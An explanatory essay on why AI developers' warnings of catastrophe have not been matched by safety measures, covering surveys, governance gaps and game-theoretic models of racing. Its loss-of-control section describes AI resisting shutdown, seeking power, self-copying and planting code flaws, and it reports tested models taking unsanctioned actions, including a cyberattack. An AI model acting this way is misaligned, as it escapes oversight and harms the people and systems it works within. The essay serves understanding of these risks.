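# Why Warnings About AI Risk Have Not Produced Matching Safety Measures

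## Who is worried about AI, and what has been done about it

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence say it could cause a catastrophe, and some think it could cause human extinction. Measures against that danger remain mostly voluntary, partial or delayed. Observers disagree about why. Some cite competition between companies and between countries. Others suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them, or think the evidence is still too weak to justify expensive rules. Some people inside the industry believe that a careful company does more for safety by building AI than by leaving the work to others. Other critics blame governments.

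The mismatch drew wide attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and wrote on the social network X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". A superintelligence would be a system that greatly outperforms humans at almost every kind of mental work.

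Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. By June, Anthropic had released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it continued to work on stronger ones. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without authorisation during security tests. Both were nevertheless reportedly developing more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training one on 28 August.

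### What the warnings are about

The feared harms fall into two broad categories, misuse and loss of control. Misuse can happen without any malfunction in the AI system, which only has to follow the wrong person's instructions. AI could make it much easier to design a biological weapon, launch a devastating cyberattack or cripple critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

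Developers could lose control of an AI system if it learns goals they did not intend. They commonly train a system by rewarding it for something measurable that stands in for what they actually want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a racing game whose developers rewarded it for collecting points. They expected it to win the race, but it went round in circles picking up points. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) adds that training data never covers every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue unwanted goals in a new one.

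This error is harmless in a game but worrying in a system that can plan, write software and deal with people. Whatever its goal, such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. It would also have a reason to seek money, influence and computing power, which help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Bengio and colleagues describe how such a system could copy itself across server networks, win people's trust, or plant security flaws in the code it writes and exploit them later. They also describe how companies and armies could hand over decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and drop human checks for fear of falling behind rivals who have already done so.

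Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would leave less time to notice and correct such failures. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. In July 2025, Brookings called the prospect of superintelligence remote because AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of a human technician. That reasoning no longer holds, because within little more than a year AI had become much better at speeding up AI research. By then, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure.

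### Letters, resignations and surveys

Specialists were publicly worried about AI years before ChatGPT. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were among those who warned about superintelligent systems in 2014. Organised warnings began in earnest in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments" and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May, several hundred well-known figures, many of them AI scientists, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

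Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later amid disputes over safety. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares these episodes with Coxon's and finds the argument much the same each time. However, Coxon's post drew over 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg rightly adds that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it repeated, so the larger audience does not make Coxon more credible than Hinton.

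Statements like these come from people who chose to speak. To learn what AI researchers in general think, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, reporting the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to roughly 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. Everyone received a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person then received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random to test how much the wording mattered. The most general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

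| Outcome that respondents judged | Answers | Median probability | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run result of such machines, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

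The researchers' estimates varied widely. For the most general extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this mean to compare the researchers with the audience of an event at Harvard University. Still, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. While 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress, with 35% saying that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% saying faster progress would.

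Some critics of the survey say that worried people were more likely to reply. Grace's organisation answers this well in AI Impacts' *FAQ*: the invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had given the subject little thought produced the same 5% median as everyone else. A second objection is harder to answer. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and conceals how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues concede that experts often forecast badly. They also cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. The 5% median is best read as a sign that the typical AI researcher did not dismiss the danger, and is a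 poor measure of how large the danger is.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Their response rate was lower than Grace's. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7.6% began the survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The two sets of results are more compatible than the dispute suggests, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fraud next year. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, too, more respondents thought false information deserved serious concern than any other scenario.

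In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) received responses from 111 experts, about 10% of those contacted. Respondents tended either to see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves or to expect that advanced AI will develop drives of its own and may escape control. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. Nearly two-thirds had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", and the people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Field suggests that better explanation would help, but the causation could equally run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

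More recent surveys cover different groups and disasters, and their headline figures are easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

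In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 types of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Because a financial disaster would qualify, these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the study, reports that only five risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, which are technical, organisational or legal measures meant to make harm from AI less likely or less severe.

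Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* in February 2026 found a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with its 59 respondents giving answers from 5% to 95%. High estimates were to be expected, since the respondents had gathered for a summit on existential risk. By contrast, Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The study's narrower definition and the four years of rapid progress that followed explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

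### Three gaps between warning and action

The failure to act on AI risk is at least three separate failures, though people often talk about them as one. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An AI company's statement of concern is weak evidence of what it will do next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September 2026 that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for everyone. OpenAI had started training its next model nine days earlier. A company can want a rule that binds all its competitors and still refuse to stop alone, so this need not be hypocrisy.

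There is also a gap between expert worry and law, which could persist even if every company kept its word. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of the US national security professionals surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050. About 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed their limit for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation in anonymous answers, but the institute observed that few called for it in public.

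Another obstacle is that the technical ability to prevent the danger lags behind the danger itself. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in support of Coxon that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If that is right, even a sincere company under a strict law would not know how to make a superintelligence safe. The law could make the company wait or pay for research, but could not supply the missing method. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. There are more familiar ways to guard against misuse, such as access controls and protecting the models from theft.

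### What adequate measures would contain

In a 2024 paper, Bengio and 24 colleagues, including Hinton and the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman, judged that society's response was "incommensurate" with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress. Existing rules were often voluntary, covered few countries, and left out military systems and models still in development. That judgment describes the response as of 2024, and new laws and company policies have followed. The paper remains useful for its account of what a serious response would include.

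Because nobody knows how fast AI will improve, Bengio and colleagues want requirements that take effect automatically when a model reaches a given capability and relax if progress slows. One such threshold might be the ability to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. To test for abilities like this, they call for outside auditors with deep access to the model from the start of its development. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Bengio and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays within limits set by the government. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way.

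None of this has much force unless somebody can refuse permission. The paper proposes that governments prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it when they see worrying capabilities. It also proposes holding developers liable for foreseeable and preventable harm. As a stopgap, it recommends that companies publish commitments to take specific measures if their models reach specific danger points. Such documents, now called safety frameworks, are voluntary except where legislators have since given them legal force. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030 at 50%.

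In 2026 one analyst tried to measure how far existing rules fall short by scoring 21 prominent governance instruments against 29 risks. The instruments included the European Union's AI Act, company safety frameworks and international declarations. A score of 0 meant that the text did not mention the risk, 1 that it mentioned the risk, 2 that it contained specific provisions, and 3 that audits, penalties or other enforcement backed those provisions. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the combinations of instrument and category scored 0 and only 2% scored 3.

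There are reasons to be cautious about the average. One analyst chose the instruments, divided up the risks and assigned the scores, though they published their reasoning for others to challenge. The scores are based only on the texts, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy. Averaging can also hide good coverage. If one strong law dealt fully with a risk and the other 20 instruments didn't cover it, that risk would score 0.14 out of 3 despite being well covered wherever the law applied. A low average shows that most documents don't address most risks, which is unsurprising because they were written for different purposes.

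On alignment and control, Anthropic's safety framework scored 2.3 and the EU's AI Act scored 1.3. The most specific rules about losing control of AI were those that companies had written for themselves. Nearly all the enforceable provisions, however, came from the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

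## The view that competition traps developers who would prefer to slow down

One explanation is that the people who run AI companies sincerely fear what they are building and would prefer to build it more slowly, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and leave the danger almost unchanged. The result is a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties would like to avoid but none can avoid alone.

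In September 2026 the heads of the leading US developers conditionally endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping development. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, depend on coordination across the industry. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

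Suppose one frontier developer stops training stronger models for a year while the others continue. Customers move to whichever model does their work best. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems leave for a rival, and investors move their money to companies that are growing faster. At the end of the year the dangerous capability exists anyway, built by companies that worried less about it. The cautious company has lost income and influence, and the public is hardly safer. Even a company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe could accept this argument and keep training stronger models.

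### How money turns competition into daily pressure

Anthropic's finances show how competition affects everyday decisions. In October 2026 the company filed a Form S-1, which a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion on hand. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic has to grow very fast or raise far more money to meet them.

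A developer's growth depends on keeping up with rivals. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a few months of weaker models, when users disliked some of them and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If that can slow growth, a year without a new model would presumably slow it much more.

Staff have a stake in growth too. AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, so a slowdown can shrink their savings, and a rival that keeps growing can offer them a better pay package. Anthropic's employees will also gain some formal power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee shares that carry no economic rights but let holders vote on certain limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust,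 a body of financially disinterested trustees who can elect most of the board. Not all employees want growth above all else, however. In July 2026, staff at frontier developers appealed for ways to slow down.

These pressures can reduce safety work even if nobody decides that safety is unimportant. A company can use the same chips to serve customers, train its next model or run safety experiments, and the safety experiments are the hardest to justify to an investor. A manager who gives the safety team less computing time because a rival has just released a better model may be making a reasonable decision for that week, but rivals release better models so often that the safety team can keep losing computing time.

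Anthropic could probably survive a pause of several months. It had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. But it might fall behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to them if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Quartz reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap". Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a decision that hurt AI companies would probably hurt the whole economy.

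### A game between two companies

An invented example shows when competition leaves a company no good alternative to racing. Two equally strong companies each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each earns 60 and the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If only one races, it earns 90, the other earns 10, and the chance is 20%. If both race, each earns 50 and the chance is 30%. A catastrophe costs each company an amount L, whichever of them caused it. All amounts are in arbitrary units, such as billions of dollars.

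Each company values a choice at its earnings minus the probability of catastrophe times L, its loss if a catastrophe occurs. If the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 60 − 0.05L and racing is worth 90 − 0.20L. Racing earns 30 more but adds 15 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice when 0.15L is less than 30, or L is below 200. If the rival races, slowing down is worth 10 − 0.20L and racing is worth 50 − 0.30L. Racing then earns 40 more and adds 10 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice when L is below 400.

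| Loss L | Slow down, rival slows down | Race, rival slows down | Slow down, rival races | Race, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 70 | −10 | 20 |
| 300 | 45 | 30 | −50 | −40 |
| 500 | 35 | −10 | −90 | −100 |

When L is below 200, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. Yet both would do better if both slowed down. With L at 100, each would then have 55 instead of 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve the problem, since each company gains by breaking it.

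Between 200 and 400, a company should slow down if its rival does and race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Either outcome can last once both companies expect it. To slow down together, the companies need confidence in each other but not penalties, because neither gains by racing against a rival that has really slowed down. Above 400, each company should slow down even if the other races.

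Martin compares the real companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' statements fit a stag hunt at least as well, because they say they would slow down if the others did. But these statements don't show which game the companies are in, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to agree to slow down. The two games would differ after an agreement, if a company could cheat without anyone noticing. It would gain by cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt if it expected the others to comply.

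Because the earnings and the risks are the same in all three cases, the trap depends on how much of the loss a company counts as its own. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a company may give too little weight to extreme disasters if it can't lose more than it can afford to pay. A disaster that kills a million people and one that kills a billion could both bankrupt the company, costing its shareholders the same amount. Higher insurance premiums could in principle make a company pay for extra risk in advance. But according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

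Company leaders can still consider more than the company's money, because a catastrophe could kill them and their families. The law may also allow them to consider everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Strict liability for disasters would raise L further, but only up to the amount a company could pay.

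The game also assumes that one company's restraint cuts the risk for everyone from 30% to 20%, even while the other races. People who feel trapped often doubt this. Suppose the risk is 30% whenever anybody races. Against a racing rival, slowing down is worth 10 − 0.30L and racing is worth 50 − 0.30L. Racing is better by 40 however bad the catastrophe, because the company faces the same risk either way. But an agreement becomes more attractive, because racing while the rival slows down now adds 25 percentage points of risk. Keeping to the agreement is therefore better whenever L is above 120. A company that believed this would never slow down first but would be eager to slow down together with its rival, which is close to what developers said in September 2026.

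*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a formal model in which the winner takes everything and all players suffer the catastrophe, whoever causes it. Players in the model race however large the catastrophe is, because the fear of coming second makes waiting worth too little. People disagree about whether a company should slow down alone largely because they disagree about whether its restraint would reduce the danger or only change who causes it.

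### Racing to the Precipice

Companies decide how much testing to do, how long to wait and which risks to accept, rather than simply racing or slowing down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper by researchers at the University of Oxford, models safety as a sliding scale. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

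A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is small, a team that skimps on safety can easily beat a more skilled one.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this exceeds 1, they take every precaution.

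A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, takes more care the more capable it is. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. It would then value winning at s − Δ and letting the leader win at (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the second team gains by overtaking.

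| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ is at least en |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the winner | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

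In an example with two teams, enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and μ is 2. If the teams know neither team's capability, both choose complete safety because en is also 2, so there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, and the probability of disaster is one in three. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1, and the probability rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

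| What each team knows (μ = 2) | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 53% |

Surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Teams that know neither of these things have less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but more knowledge does not always raise the risk. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. More competitors usually raise the risk as well. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, more competitors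 can lower the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot bargain, so knowing about a rival only helps them compete. But companies that want to slow down together need to know whether the others are keeping their word, so the model does not show that developers should keep their progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

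### What makes cooperation possible

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, asked what would make a company cooperate, meaning maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. Suppose the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither does. It should cooperate when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

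In the stag hunt above, this gives the minimum probability a company must assign to its rival slowing down before it will slow down itself. That minimum is 67% when L is 250, 40% when L is 300, and 18% when L is 350. A company that takes the catastrophe more seriously can therefore slow down in response to a weaker promise from its rival.

Five changes can make cooperation more attractive to a company: it becomes more confident that its rival will cooperate, expects more from success together, stands to lose less if it cooperates alone, stands to gain less by exploiting a rival's restraint, or expects a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. Warnings about AI mainly bring about the last of these. This may be why they have not been enough by themselves, since a careful company is still just as exposed if its rival ignores them.

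Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because they can build trust early and respond if one cheats. Askell and colleagues therefore think their single-round analysis probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. The exception is very rapid progress, which could leave companies with something closer to one decisive round.

Drug companies also profit from being early, but racing doesn't lead them to routinely sell dangerous drugs. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which hold drug companies responsible for more of the harm they cause. These forces are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. Many of the people at risk never bought the product, and future generations cannot sue. Learning from product failures is reasonable for faulty brakes, but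 not when a failure could cause an irreversible disaster.

### What newer models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured on a scale where 1 is the fastest possible speed of AI development. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is a single figure that summarizes the danger of racing.

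If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting mutual restraint is not. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would rather pace together, but if the rival keeps racing, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

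This middle range is much like the stag hunt, but the low range of hazard differs from the prisoner's dilemma because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Firms that care only about profit are therefore not trapped, even if the public bears a serious risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to society.

They also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. If a firm can develop a model privately for months before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, a long enough delay can make pacing collapse. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because knowing that a rival is close can tempt a company to take risks, while knowing that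 the rival will notice cheating can deter it from cheating.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. In its scenario, three developers start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each devotes half of its computing power to making models more capable, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a single rule set that share at the same level for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

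The gap is so large mostly because a racing developer hopes to beat its rivals to a commercial prize. Under the common rule, a developer accepts another month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer wants a cut of 8.3 points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the hope of winning the prize, 0.50 from counting only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience for future profits.

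In the model, a developer that slows down alone still reduces the risk. If one developer slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is only 27% of the improvement from a rule for everyone, but it would be a very large reduction for one company to achieve if the figures are right. A developer in the model may still refuse to slow down, even though it could reduce the risk, because it would bear most of the loss and receive only part of the benefit.

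These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on research, and calculated how strong competition must be to explain that choice. The model therefore cannot prove that competition causes them to race. If the risk of catastrophe were 25% instead, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, and the commercial contest would explain less of the gap. The calculation also leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers along the way.

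In Gan's baseline, the risk also rises with the number of racing developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four. If every developer published its research findings immediately, however, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the common rule's pace. Real companies publish late or not at all, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

### Whether the trap is as tight as it looks

All these results depend on how much better it is to come first. In many markets the advantage is small, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite arguments that the advantages of coming later often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own analysis as a pessimistic case. Narrowing the gap in rewards has large effects. If the lone racer in the two-company game earned 65 instead of 90, and the company that slowed down earned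 45 instead of 10, the prisoner's dilemma would end at L = 33 and slowing down alone would be worthwhile from L = 50. Gan finds that a contest half as decisive would cut the risk from 75% to 49%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about countries. In its model, a number W between 0 and 1 measures how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it. If W is 0, the loser does as well as the winner, so racing adds danger and brings no reward. Anthropic struggled against its rivals in its third quarter and still grew by 45%, which is some evidence that AI is not yet a winner-takes-all market.

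The usual reply is that the market could change quickly, because AI that does AI research might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Companies that expect this have a reason to race now, even if they aren't certain it will happen, and Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on recursive self-improvement. Evidence from today's market therefore weakens the case that competition traps developers now, but it is a much poorer guide to the period that worries people most.

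Safety may be profitable when customers can see and need it. Customers generally prefer reliable products, and an accident can damage a company's reputation. A bank has good reasons to choose a model that does not leak its data, and a developer that can prove its product is safer may charge more. But companies have much less commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would fall mostly on strangers. Restrictions on how a model is used can also drive customers away. Nolan describes how President Trump directed US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

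A company that is well ahead can spend some of its lead on safety and still finish first, which is a serious objection to any leader's claim that it has no choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a leader takes every precaution once its lead is at least as large as e. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may even pause and let its rival catch up if it expects both to pace afterwards.

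One developer's lead can make a rival more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead, and players were more likely to keep choosing it after both had done so. Unsafe choices remained common even when the maximum private risk was 90%. The laboratory game left out the staff, regulators and public opinion that real AI executives face. Still, the result suggests that a leader's restraint may not be enough to prevent unsafe development if the company in second place thinks it has one last chance to catch up.

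Believing too firmly in the trap is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that racing is always the best choice and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Martin observes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, where people assume that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually build it. A company that repeats this gives its rivals less reason to expect restraint. In a stag hunt, expecting others to race can be enough to keep everyone racing.

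Competition most easily explains why a company avoids safety measures that would delay its progress by months or use a large share of its computing power. It is a much weaker excuse for skipping measures that take little time or money. Even when competition does trap a company, that may be partly because the company gives so little weight to the public's losses.

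## The view that the warnings serve the companies that issue them

If competition explains the lack of matching safety measures, company leaders sincerely fear the risks, but their rivals prevent them from acting on that fear. Some critics doubt that the leaders are afraid, and others think the fear matters less than what the companies gain by talking about it.

These critics make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that talk of extinction advertises the product, since only a very powerful technology could end the world. The second is that such talk helps established companies get rules that burden their rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture. The third is that talk of distant dangers distracts people from the harms AI already causes.

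### How a warning could pay

Investors want to know whether AI will transform the economy or merely improve some software. A chief executive who says that AI could overpower humanity implies that it will transform the economy, and the statement sounds more like an admission than a sales pitch. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers. Investors still bought the shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But US companies must disclose serious risks to investors, so Anthropic had a reason to include the passage even if it put buyers off.

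A warning may also protect a company's reputation. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* suggested that the companies' policy papers could serve as "reputational insurance", letting the companies avoid slowing down and still say later that they had warned everyone.

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The reasoning is that audits, lawyers and safety tests cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so a rule that Anthropic can easily afford to follow could ruin a start-up.

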